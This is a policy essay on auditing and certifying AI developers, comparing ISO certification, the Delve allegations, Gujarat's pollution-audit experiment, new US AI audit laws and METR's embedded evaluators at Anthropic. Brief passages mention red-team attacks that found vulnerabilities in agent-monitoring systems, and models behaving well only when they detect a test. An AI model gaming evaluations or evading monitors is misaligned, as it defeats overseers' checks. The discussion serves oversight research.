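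The low grades that OpenAI and Anthropic received for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's Index are consistent with their certificates, because the standard requires only an orderly process for managing AI risk.

Certification still has practical uses. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that standards gave his company a structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy while legislation lagged behind. Small suppliers may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, though large developers can easily afford an audit.

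In July 2026 two European standards bodies published a standard on how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 does not give them this benefit. The presumption will give companies more to gain from producing the documents without carrying out the controls they describe.

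### What studies of older standards found

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. As recently as January 2026, the consultancy BCG announced that it was among the first hundred organisations in the world to be certified to it, according to Explore Agentic. The older standards have a much longer record.

Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that adopting the standard tended to lead to ceremonial behaviour, intended to make the organisation appear to conform. This is much like the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described. Nine cases are too few to estimate how common such behaviour is, and without uncertified organisations for comparison, the study cannot establish whether certified ones pollute more or less than others.

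Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed firms in China that held ISO 9000 quality-management certificates to find out why some implement the standard in substance and others only symbolically. Firms chose how thoroughly to implement it according to what their customers preferred, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from them. In the terms of the earlier formula, customers can raise both the chance of detection and the loss that follows, but a customer who only wants a copy of the certificate for its files does neither.

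*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared the environmental results of facilities with and without ISO 14001 certificates, and separated the certified ones by how well they had implemented the standard.

| Certified facilities | Environmental performance compared with uncertified facilities |
|---|---|
| All | No significant difference |
| Low-quality implementation | No significant difference |
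| High-quality implementation | Better |

The certificate alone was therefore a poor guide to a facility's environmental performance. Certification could still have had an effect at some plants. Suppose that 40 of 100 certified plants implement the standard well and cut their pollution by 20%, while the other 60 change nothing. The average cut is 8%, which a study could easily miss because pollution varies so much between plants for other reasons. Plants that implemented the standard carefully may also have done better because they were already well run, and might have polluted less even without a certificate.

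Companies choose whether to certify, so a simple comparison could confuse the effect of the certificate with the kind of company that wants one. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, tried to deal with this problem using data on toxic releases from American factories that make transport equipment. They used an instrumental variable, meaning a factor that affects whether a plant certifies but should not affect its pollution in any other way. They also estimated the effect separately for plants with low and high releases.

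They concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt ISO 14001 might be an effective way for governments to reduce pollution. An earlier version of the study, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), found a statistically significant reduction among the top 10% by level of release. A real reduction in this group is plausible, because heavy polluters have more to cut and probably attract more attention from regulators and neighbours. But the result comes from one industry, and it depends on the instrument affecting pollution only through ISO 14001 adoption, which researchers can argue for but never fully prove.

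The two sets of findings are reasonably consistent. ISO 14001 seems to help some plants, particularly those that implement it seriously or have a lot of pollution to remove, and to change little at others. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell these plants apart.

Researchers were able to establish this because toxic releases can be measured in kilograms. There is no comparable measure of the risk of catastrophe from an AI model, so nobody can yet repeat the test for ISO/IEC 42001. Researchers could start with a narrower question, such as whether certified developers fix reported faults faster than uncertified ones.

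### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, an American start-up, of selling fake compliance. Delve denies this, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

Delve used AI agents to collect audit evidence, write reports and watch for gaps in compliance. It promised certification in days instead of weeks or months, and in January 2026 its co-founder Selin Kocalar told Inc. that it had more than 1,000 customers. Many wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. SOC 2 is not an ISO standard, but according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations also cover ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard whose structure ISO/IEC 42001 shares.

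DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former customer, alleged that Delve gave its clients minutes of board meetings, test results and descriptions of processes that had never taken place, and that clients could either adopt this evidence or do most of the work by hand. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions before any independent review and that the audit firms simply approved them. *Scandalo Delve* (Blasting News, 2026) reports that these claims relied on a leaked spreadsheet with hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver found that 99.8% of the SOC 2 drafts had the same text, including the same grammatical errors, and differed only in the client's name, logo and signature.

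That percentage is 493 of 494 reports. A later article, Blasting News' *Delve si separa da Y Combinator tra le accuse* (2026), describes the 493 reports as 99.8% identical to each other. This seems to be a misreading, since 493 divided by 494 is 99.8%.

Delve replied that it is an automation platform and that only independent, licensed auditors issue reports. It said it supplies templates to help clients document their processes, as every compliance platform does. In a statement carried by Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, the company accused DeepDelver of using "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought the service under false pretences and stolen internal data for a smear campaign.

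He also wrote that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and apologised to customers. The company announced a new network of auditors and offered all customers free repeat audits and security tests. In early April Kocalar confirmed that Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, had parted ways. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* also mentions a class action, but neither that nor the split with Y Combinator is a finding that the allegations are true.

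Whether DeepDelver was a whistleblower or a thief makes little difference to whether the reports were real, since a stolen document can be authentic. Delve's point about templates is more relevant, because hundreds of small software companies could honestly adopt the same password policy. But they could not honestly share board minutes, which record a particular meeting. The dispute therefore depends on whether Delve gave its clients blank forms to complete or finished records to accept. The repeat audits could be good evidence on this if Delve published how many clients' controls the new auditors found working.

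Some of Delve's customers may have believed they were getting genuine certification faster. IANS warns that if the certificates were flawed, the companies that relied on them may still be liable.

### How templated evidence shows

Templated evidence is audit evidence prepared in advance and reused for several organisations, with little connection to what any of them does. It leaves traces that a careful reader can look for, but each trace can have an honest explanation.

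The most obvious trace of copying is identical text. Some of it is harmless, because auditors use standard wording for their opinions and criteria. A comparison should focus on the parts that ought to differ, such as the description of the client's system, the people interviewed and the results of each test. A shared spelling mistake in those parts is better evidence of copying than a shared paragraph of legal wording. The research records that some South Korean consultancies write for their clients could contain the same kind of repeated text.

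Inconsistent dates are harder to explain away. Suppose a company begins using a customer database in May, but its audit file contains a March review of who had access to it. The company may have copied the review from an older database or never carried one out. Four quarterly reviews created on the same afternoon raise a similar doubt. An auditor can check by comparing the dates in the documents with the computer's logs. Records that appear very quickly are also a warning sign, because software can gather existing evidence quickly but cannot produce six months of genuine records for a control that began last week.

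Audit reports without exceptions are suspicious mainly in large numbers. An exception is a control that did not work as described, such as when a former employee kept a password for a week. If audits were independent and one honest audit in ten found at least one exception, the chance of 50 clean reports in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. But a platform that helps its clients fix faults before the auditor arrives could honestly produce many more clean reports, so a long run of them is a reason to look at the underlying records.

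Customers can rarely see these patterns because each usually has only one report. In the Delve case, comparing reports became possible only after a leak. But certification bodies hold the files of many clients, and accreditation bodies can inspect those files, so either could routinely search for repeated text. This search will become less useful as AI models make it easy to rewrite the same invented evidence in hundreds of ways. Logs and interviews should remain useful for longer, since somebody would have to forge the logs and coach the staff.

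### What a reader of a certificate can check

Readers of a certificate should check its scope first, because it may exclude the product they care about. A company considering an AI model for medical advice should check whether the scope includes that model or the team that develops it, and which sites and activities it covers. It can also ask for the statement of applicability, which would show the controls the developer decided it didn't need.

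Accreditation needs to be checked separately for each standard. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* is unusually clear that the firm, although an accredited certification body, does not yet hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and that no certificate issued under its scheme for that standard is accredited. A less careful firm could let readers assume that its general accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. The public registers of UKAS, RvA and ANAB, an American accreditation body, are more reliable than a logo on a certificate.

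The certificate seldom shows how long the audit took, but a large customer can ask. Suppose that auditors spend six working days on a developer with 20 AI systems, and that meetings and report-writing take one of those days. The remaining 40 hours allow only two hours per system, so the auditors would probably examine fewer systems in more depth. If four of the 20 risk assessments were invented and the auditors checked five systems at random, they would have about a 28% chance of missing all four. If the developer chose the five systems, it could leave out all four with invented assessments. It is therefore useful for the customer to ask both how many days the audit took and how the auditors picked their sample.

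Nonconformities are probably the most informative part of an audit, but most certificates do not mention them. A customer can ask for the audit report, or at least for the number of major and minor nonconformities and what the company did about each. A report with none may come from an excellent company or a careless auditor. It is weaker evidence of a functioning system than a report that records a serious fault, the change the developer made and the auditor's later check that the change worked, even though the second report looks worse to prospective customers.

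## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and AI audit rules

Companies seeking an ISO certificate choose and pay their own auditors, as do employers covered by New York City's hiring law. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Four economists measured the effect of this incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing who hired and paid the auditors of industrial plants. Since July 2026, Illinois, California and the White House have introduced audit arrangements for AI developers, but none of them assigns auditors the way the economists did.

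### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Private firms audit industrial plants in Gujarat and report whether their emissions meet the legal limits. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

In a two-year field experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared plants under a reformed audit system with plants that kept the usual one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

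The researchers assigned auditors to the reformed plants at random, so these plants could no longer choose a lenient one. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee. The researchers also had the auditors' readings back-checked, and later paid auditors for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues found that the usual audit system was "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically passed plants whose emissions were typically higher than the audits stated, so a regulator who relied on the audits would have been badly misled.

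Auditors under the reform reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants. The plants they audited also cut their pollution. Since the reform changed only the auditing, the plants probably did this because bad readings now reached the regulator, whereas before they could pay for false ones.

### Why readings just below the limit are suspicious

Under the usual system, auditors reported readings that clustered just below the legal limit. A plant's emissions depend on its fuel, the age of its equipment and how well its staff maintain the filters. Nothing physical changes at the limit, so honestly reported readings from many plants should spread fairly smoothly across it, with about as many slightly above as slightly below.

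Suppose the limit is 100 units and 200 auditors send in reports. If 90 of the readings fall between 90 and 100 and only four fall between 100 and 110, somebody has probably changed readings from above the limit to below it. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one between 90 and 100, because it lets the plant pass and is more believable than a reading near zero from an old coal boiler.

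Honest readings can also cluster just under the limit, because cleaning up costs money and plants might run their filters only hard enough to comply. In that case, the back-checks would have found the same cluster, but they found that true emissions were typically higher. A regulator can therefore use clustering as a first test, since it needs only the reports already on file, and then send someone to measure again.

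### What the experiment cannot separate

The earlier comparison between the cost of real work and the cost of paperwork also applies to an auditor, with one addition. Let c be the cost of measuring properly and c₀ the cost of making up a reading. Let V be the future business an auditor loses by failing a client, q the chance that a back-check exposes a false reading, and P what the auditor then loses. A false pass is the more profitable choice when

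(c − c₀) + V > qP

Suppose, using invented numbers, that measuring costs $700, making up a reading costs $50, and keeping the client (V) is worth $500. A false pass saves the auditor $650 and keeps the client, for a total gain of $1,150. Without back-checks, the chance of being caught (q) is close to zero, so nothing offsets this gain. Random assignment and central payment reduce V to about zero, which leaves a gain of $650. If back-checks then expose one false reading in five, a penalty above $3,250 makes a false pass unprofitable. Without random assignment and central payment, the penalty would have to exceed $5,750.

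Each part of the reform changes a different term, but the reformed plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Back-checks alone might have achieved most of it, or they might have achieved little while plants still chose their auditors. Accuracy pay was added later, so comparing the periods before and after could partly indicate its effect, but by then auditors had also had time to learn that the back-checks were real.

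Measuring the effect of each part separately would have taken several more groups of plants, each with a different combination of parts. So legislators who adopt only one part, such as a rule that auditors must be independent, can't cite Gujarat as proof that it works by itself. The study also doesn't show that every auditor paid by a client lies. It covers one state, and auditors elsewhere may have more to fear from lawsuits or the loss of a licence.

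### Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its audit duty applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who hire their own auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Plants in Gujarat also hired their own auditors under the state's usual system.

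The Illinois law still requires more of developers than earlier laws did. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. The firm compares the audit duty with those in the European Union's Digital Services Act and in a South Carolina law on the design of online services for children. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also sets rules on the auditor's access, reporting, record-keeping and publishing the results.

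Legislators amended the bill after several groups raised concerns, including Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The changes clarified the auditor's qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Qualifications matter because hardly anyone has audited a frontier developer. But a well-qualified auditor can still want to keep a client, so clarifying the qualifications does not reduce V.

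Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation. State officials can ask for the unredacted audit report and follow the auditor's reasoning, but a back-check would require someone to repeat part of the audit without relying on the first auditor's notes. The state may be able to fund this from the proportional fees that large developers must pay towards administering the act. A legislature could use the same fees to pay auditors from a central pool.

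A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must list any federal laws, regulations or guidance with substantially equivalent or stricter requirements, and complying with these may satisfy the matching Illinois duty. Before accepting a federal substitute, the state would be sensible to compare who chooses and pays the auditor under each rule.

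California passed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and models. It takes effect on 1 January and requires these organisations to have appropriate expertise, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary of a March draft, lists a ban on conflicts of interest and a procedure for reporting auditor misconduct.

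A registry can raise P, because an auditor struck off it loses more than one client. It has much less effect on V, because a developer free to pick any registered auditor can still look for the most lenient. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can also stay out. The framework may mainly benefit more careful companies, by giving them a recognised way to prove that they are careful.

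The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that AI auditing lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors, so a registry would encourage questionable audits and create distrust. This is a serious objection, because a state listing makes a poor auditor look respectable. But professions usually develop standards while practising, and a registry at least gives the state a list of auditors whose work it can compare.

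### The White House accord's auditor clause

The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company will monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and have a committee of independent directors oversee both. Each will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

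The clause does not specify who chooses or pays the auditor, or what the auditor may publish. It names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditor's reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree standards, so the firms under audit will have a large say in how auditors judge them.

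The words "as intended" also limit the audit. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring software runs every day and flags what its designers intended, without checking whether those are the right things to flag. Such an audit would miss a means–ends gap, as the one in Illinois would. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page, so it would be unfair to expect it to settle all this. The companies can still use their contracts with auditors to fill the gaps, and Anthropic has published some of its terms.

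### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They have company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague. Evaluators who work inside a company like this are called embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead, outside evaluators will see this information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

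Evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The restriction on architecture is the most likely to matter for safety. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, an evaluator would want to know if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

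METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

These rules are considerably better than a veto. If Anthropic cut a damaging passage without good reason, METR could say so publicly, and the suspicion might hurt the company more than the passage would have. But readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic or METR was right. Illinois partly solves this problem by letting its officials request the unredacted version of an audit report, so they could decide whether a cut was fair. A similar right to see METR's full reports would make the redaction rules much stronger.

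Only some evaluators get these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Requiring approval is easier to defend in this field than in most, because a careless paragraph could help somebody build a weapon, but it also means the public may see only the reviews the company was willing to release. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

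METR also differs from Gujarat's auditors in its funding. It takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on private donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It would therefore lose no fee by criticising Anthropic, but it could lose its access, which an organisation that studies frontier models may value as much. V is therefore smaller than for a paid auditor, but not zero.

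METR's record suggests that this has not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the review, and METR also used a version of the report containing five passages omitted from the public one. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave METR more access after both of these, which it probably would not have done if it wanted a compliant auditor.

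Attacking a monitoring system is also the closest equivalent in AI to a back-check, because the tester tries to get past the monitoring and records what happens instead of relying on the developer's description of it. In October 2026, METR reported that it had run a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, which also found new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, because they work for the regulator. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, since they will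 spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Krell is right that six people will leave a good deal unread, but they can still learn a lot by closely examining a random sample of decisions.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who rechecks | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | No routine back-check | Auditor reports to the regulator |
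| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, by lot | A central pool, at a fixed fee | Back-checks arranged by the researchers | Auditor reports to the regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | State bodies may ask for the unredacted report | The law requires publication of the results |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; reports go to a board committee |
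| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR itself rechecks Anthropic's risk reports | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not disclosed in the announcement's press coverage | SecureBio itself rechecks one chapter | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval |

### How far the comparison with pollution holds

Inspectors can measure the dust in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no agreed unit for the safety of an AI model. Without one, a regulator cannot calculate a rate of false passes or check whether results across an industry cluster just under a limit. Even where a developer sets its own limit, there are too few results to show a pattern. For example, Grok 4.1 Thinking scored just under xAI's limit for dishonesty, but that is only one result.

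A second evaluator can more easily check narrower facts, such as whether a developer ran a promised test, on which version of the model and with what score. In one respect this is simpler than checking a chimney, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model for the second evaluator to retest, while a plant may burn different fuel by the time the inspector returns. But if the model behaves well only when it detects a test, both evaluators will get the same reassuring result, and the back-check will provide little evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

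There are also too few developers for an experiment like Gujarat's. Suppose the government tried a new audit system on three of the six companies that signed the accord. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even the clearest possible result, in which all three did better than all of the others, would occur by chance one time in 20.

Random assignment would be awkward too, because evaluators specialise. A lottery might assign SecureBio to look for deceptive behaviour and Apollo Research to assess biological weapons, even though Apollo's proposal, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is about AI systems that covertly work against their developers. A lottery among the evaluators qualified in each subject would avoid this, but at present there might be only two or three to choose from. Evaluators who move between competing companies could also carry secrets with them.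 METR deals with this by keeping its Anthropic team's work hidden even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

None of these differences weakens the auditor's motive to please the client. A vague standard probably strengthens that motive, because an auditor can defend accepting a weak safety argument as a matter of judgement but has no such defence for passing a plant at twice the legal limit. Because back-checks are less able to catch a lenient AI auditor afterwards, AI audits depend more than pollution audits on who selects the auditor.

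### The case for auditors whom companies choose and pay

Somebody has to pay for audits, and developers have the money. New York City's enforcement of its hiring law shows the risk of leaving the work to an agency with limited resources and little technical expertise. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Donors have so far committed far less to METR, and they could lose interest.

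A developer may also be the best judge of who is competent, because it knows which evaluators have found real faults before. It has to trust evaluators with information that a rival or a hostile government would like to steal, so it has good reason to ask about their security before giving them access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Embedded evaluators also learn much of what they know from conversations, and engineers may talk less freely to someone imposed on them by a court or a lottery.

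Supporters of AB 1405 point to financial auditing, where companies have long hired their own auditors and investors still rely on the accounts. Critics of private AI auditors cite the same profession as a warning about conflicts of interest, and some think only state regulation is adequate. Both have a point, because financial auditors work to detailed standards and can lose their licence, while AI evaluators do not yet face either constraint.

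Evaluators have proposed some limits themselves. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It does not rule out all payment. Accenture, which helps companies deploy AI, could find the condition on other business hard to meet, and it should disclose how much of that work involves Anthropic's models. The payment condition would need careful wording to allow accuracy pay like Gujarat's, which was meant to reward correct readings whether they were good or bad for the plant.

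The argument for making developers pay for audits is stronger than the argument for letting them choose the auditor. A state could separate the two by charging developers a levy and appointing the auditors itself. If that is too slow or the state lacks the expertise, a developer could choose from a short list and then keep its auditor for a fixed term of, say, five years, with no power to dismiss it early. The auditor would still have some reason to please the developer near the end of the term, so the state might also bar it from a second one. Illinois does not require its first audits until 2028, which leaves time to add such rules.

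## South Korea's registered company research institutes

South Korea gives tax relief and other benefits to companies that run a recognised research institute. The institute is normally part of the company, and a small business can qualify with two or three researchers and a partitioned area of its office. The scheme is the closest parallel to a registered safety team, because a company benefits from reporting that particular employees do a particular kind of work. Korean officials also have years of experience finding out whether those employees really do it.

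### Registering an institute

After a preliminary consultation, a company sets up its institute and registers it online with the Korea Industrial Technology Association. The association reviews the application, issues a certificate and carries out follow-up checks. *Business-Affiliated Research Institutes, etc*, a guide from the government's investment agency, Invest Korea, gives a processing time of seven days, excluding the time a company takes to correct its documents. The association could not visit many applicants in that time, so most of the checks that could expose a shell institute have to come later.

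A registered institute needs its own research space, suitable equipment and a minimum number of researchers who do no other work. The minimum rises with the size of the company.

| Type of company | Dedicated researchers required |
|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 |
| Small company | 3, or 2 depending on its age |
| Medium-sized company | 5 |
| Larger company that is not a conglomerate | 7 |
| Conglomerate | 10 |
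| Research department (a lesser status, open to companies of any size) | 1 |

A company with a recognised institute can get a tax credit for research spending, lower local taxes on the institute's property and lower customs duties on research goods. The state also subsidises some researchers' pay and lets some work at an institute instead of doing military service. A company may therefore want the certificate even if it does little research.

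The headcount rule is much more precise than the European code of practice for AI, which calls for "appropriate" staff. Birch, the imaginary AI developer, lists eight people under safety, which would meet the minimum under a rule like Korea's for any category below a conglomerate. But seven of the eight mostly do other work, so Birch would have to make a false statement to register those seven.

A strict rule can also push honest companies to make false statements. Suppose three engineers at a small company each spend 70% of their time on research and the rest helping customers. Together they do the work of about two full-time researchers, but none counts as a dedicated researcher. Their employer has to give up the benefits, reorganise the work or misreport it. Counting hours would be fairer, but inspectors would find hours harder to check than names.

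### Looser rules and stronger inspections

The government has relaxed the entry requirements more than once. In 2020 it opened the scheme to most service industries, including delivery apps and property platforms, and let medium-sized companies use a partitioned area instead of a separate room, as small companies already could. It also raised the size limit for partitioned areas from 30 to 50 square metres, according to Hwang's *Establishing Corporate Research Centers Made Easier*. These changes were reasonable, since a software company does not need a laboratory, but they also made an institute easier to fake.

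A separate law on company research institutes took effect on 1 February 2026. Samil PwC's *Korean Tax Update* (2026) describes several further concessions. Movable partitions can now mark off the research space where fixed walls are impractical, and an institute may have more than one additional site. Some master's students on state-funded projects count as dedicated researchers. Research managers may take on other duties, but researchers still may not. A company that fell short of the standard used to have one month to meet it before losing recognition. It can now ask for an extension of up to two months.

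The law is stricter about enforcement. The Ministry of Science and ICT can inspect an institute on site, and a company that refuses without good reason can lose its recognition. A company facing revocation can no longer avoid it by cancelling its own registration. This matters because other agencies can tell from a revocation that something was wrong, whereas a voluntary cancellation looks like an ordinary business decision.

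The fines are small. Anyone who obtains recognition by deception, prepares false documents or helps with the deception can be fined up to 5 million won (about $3,500), and this could include consultants. The fine for obstructing an inspection is up to 3 million won. There is also a three-year guidance period, so the fines may have little effect before 2029.

### How a company builds a shell

A company can create a shell institute without hiring a scientist. It needs only people to list as researchers, a room and some evidence of research. Its own staff are the easiest people to list. Lee's *Government Detects 267 Cases of Research Fund Misuse and Duplicate Claims Violations* describes a related case involving government research grants, in which a company registered administrative staff as researchers and paid them 54 million won in research allowances.

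Vision Administrative Office's *Corporate R&D Lab Registration Risks When Using an Agency* (2026) adds that some agencies briefly borrow researchers from other companies or register a storage room as a laboratory. The firm is not a neutral source, because it sells registration services and warns readers against its unlicensed competitors. Still, these methods are simple and could work under the rules wherever nobody visits the laboratory.

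Evidence of research takes more effort to fake. The National Tax Service found that one company had copied other people's papers, altered or imitated their figures and photographs, and presented the result as its own research. It also found consultancies that wrote research notes and explanatory documents for clients that had done no research. These consultancies refunded their fees if the tax service discovered the false claim, according to Asia Economy's *Plagiarizing Papers and Falsely Registering Researchers*.

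The refund works like insurance against detection. In an invented example, a shell brings a company 30 million won in tax relief and the consultancy charges 5 million, so the company gains 25 million won if nobody notices. If the tax service finds out, the company has to repay the relief, along with a surcharge of 12 million won and a fine of 5 million. With the consultancy's fee, it ends up 22 million won worse off than if it had never claimed. The shell is therefore profitable on average if the chance of detection is below about 53%. If the consultancy refunds its fee after detection, the loss falls to 17 million won and the shell is profitable up to about a 60% chance of detection.

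Consultancies also make detection easier in one way. A consultancy that writes notes for 50 clients will probably reuse some of its text, so an examiner who finds one invented project may find others by asking who wrote the notes.

### The tax service's recoveries

In February 2025 the National Tax Service announced that it had recovered 27 billion won (about $19 million) from 864 companies that had wrongly claimed research tax credits, up from 2.7 billion won in 2021. The larger sum appears to be for 2024. Asia Economy's English headline gives the year as 2023, but the article says "last year" and describes an increase over three years.

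| Reason for recovery | Companies | Amount (won) | Average per company (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim failed a check of the research itself | 364 | 11.6 billion | 32 million |
| Company used a higher credit rate than it was entitled to | 69 | 6.2 billion | 90 million |
| Institute had no recognition or had lost it | 178 | 3 billion | 17 million |
| Other cases, not described | 253 | 6.2 billion | 25 million |
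| Total | 864 | 27 billion | 31 million |

Only the first group, 42% of the companies, clearly concerns doubtful research. Even some of these companies may have done real technical work that did not meet the legal definition of research. The 69 companies in the second group had claimed the special rates for new growth industries and national strategic technologies. They may have done real but ordinary research and relabelled it as strategic, which was worth far more per company than the other kinds of false claim.

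A company in the third group could have broken the rules by doing research without the required recognition, yet still have had a real laboratory. Counting all 864 companies as fake laboratories would therefore exaggerate the tax service's findings.

A company can also pay less acquisition tax on land or a building it buys for a research institute, provided the institute gains recognition within a year. The company must keep the institute open and use the property only for the institute for four years after recognition. Between May and July 2025, provincial and local officials in Gyeonggi, the province surrounding Seoul, collected 2.2 billion won from 65 institutes that had broken these conditions, according to Asia Economy's *After Receiving Tax Reductions for Company-Affiliated Research Institutes, Violations Detected*.

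A company in Seongnam owed 677 million won, almost a third of the total, after inspectors found that its institute occupied less space than the recognised area. A company in Yongin had never obtained recognition, and one in Anyang had lost it too early. Officials could have found the last two cases from records alone, but finding the missing floor space required a visit.

The province had granted 29.8 billion won of this relief to 963 institutes over five years. The share of institutes that cheated could differ from about 7% (65 of 963), because officials may not have examined all 963, and a company can miss a deadline because its builder was late or it ran out of money.

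### Payroll, floor space, text and registers

Under the 2020 rules, officials can compare a company's list of researchers with withholding-tax statements and with enrolment in South Korea's four main social insurance schemes. If a listed researcher does not appear in these records, the company may have made up the job, and if another company insures her, that company may have lent her name. A start date a few days before registration is weaker evidence of false staffing, since a company that has just opened a laboratory would have hired people for it recently.

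These records show that someone is employed but not what work she does, so all seven of Birch's product engineers would pass. An inspector would have to interview them or compare their claimed research hours with their other duties. Customer visits on 15 days in a month, for example, would conflict with a claim that an engineer did full-time research that month.

Floor space is easier to measure, because an inspector can compare the room with the company's submitted plan. The inspector can also see whether the room holds suitable equipment or boxes of stock. A company may have an innocent reason for using less space than it registered, such as simulating experiments that its researchers used to run on a bench. Movable partitions make the check less reliable, since staff can put them up for a visit and take them down afterwards, though unannounced visits would help. Floor space would be almost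 useless for checking AI safety work, and an inspector would do better to check how much computing power a team had used.

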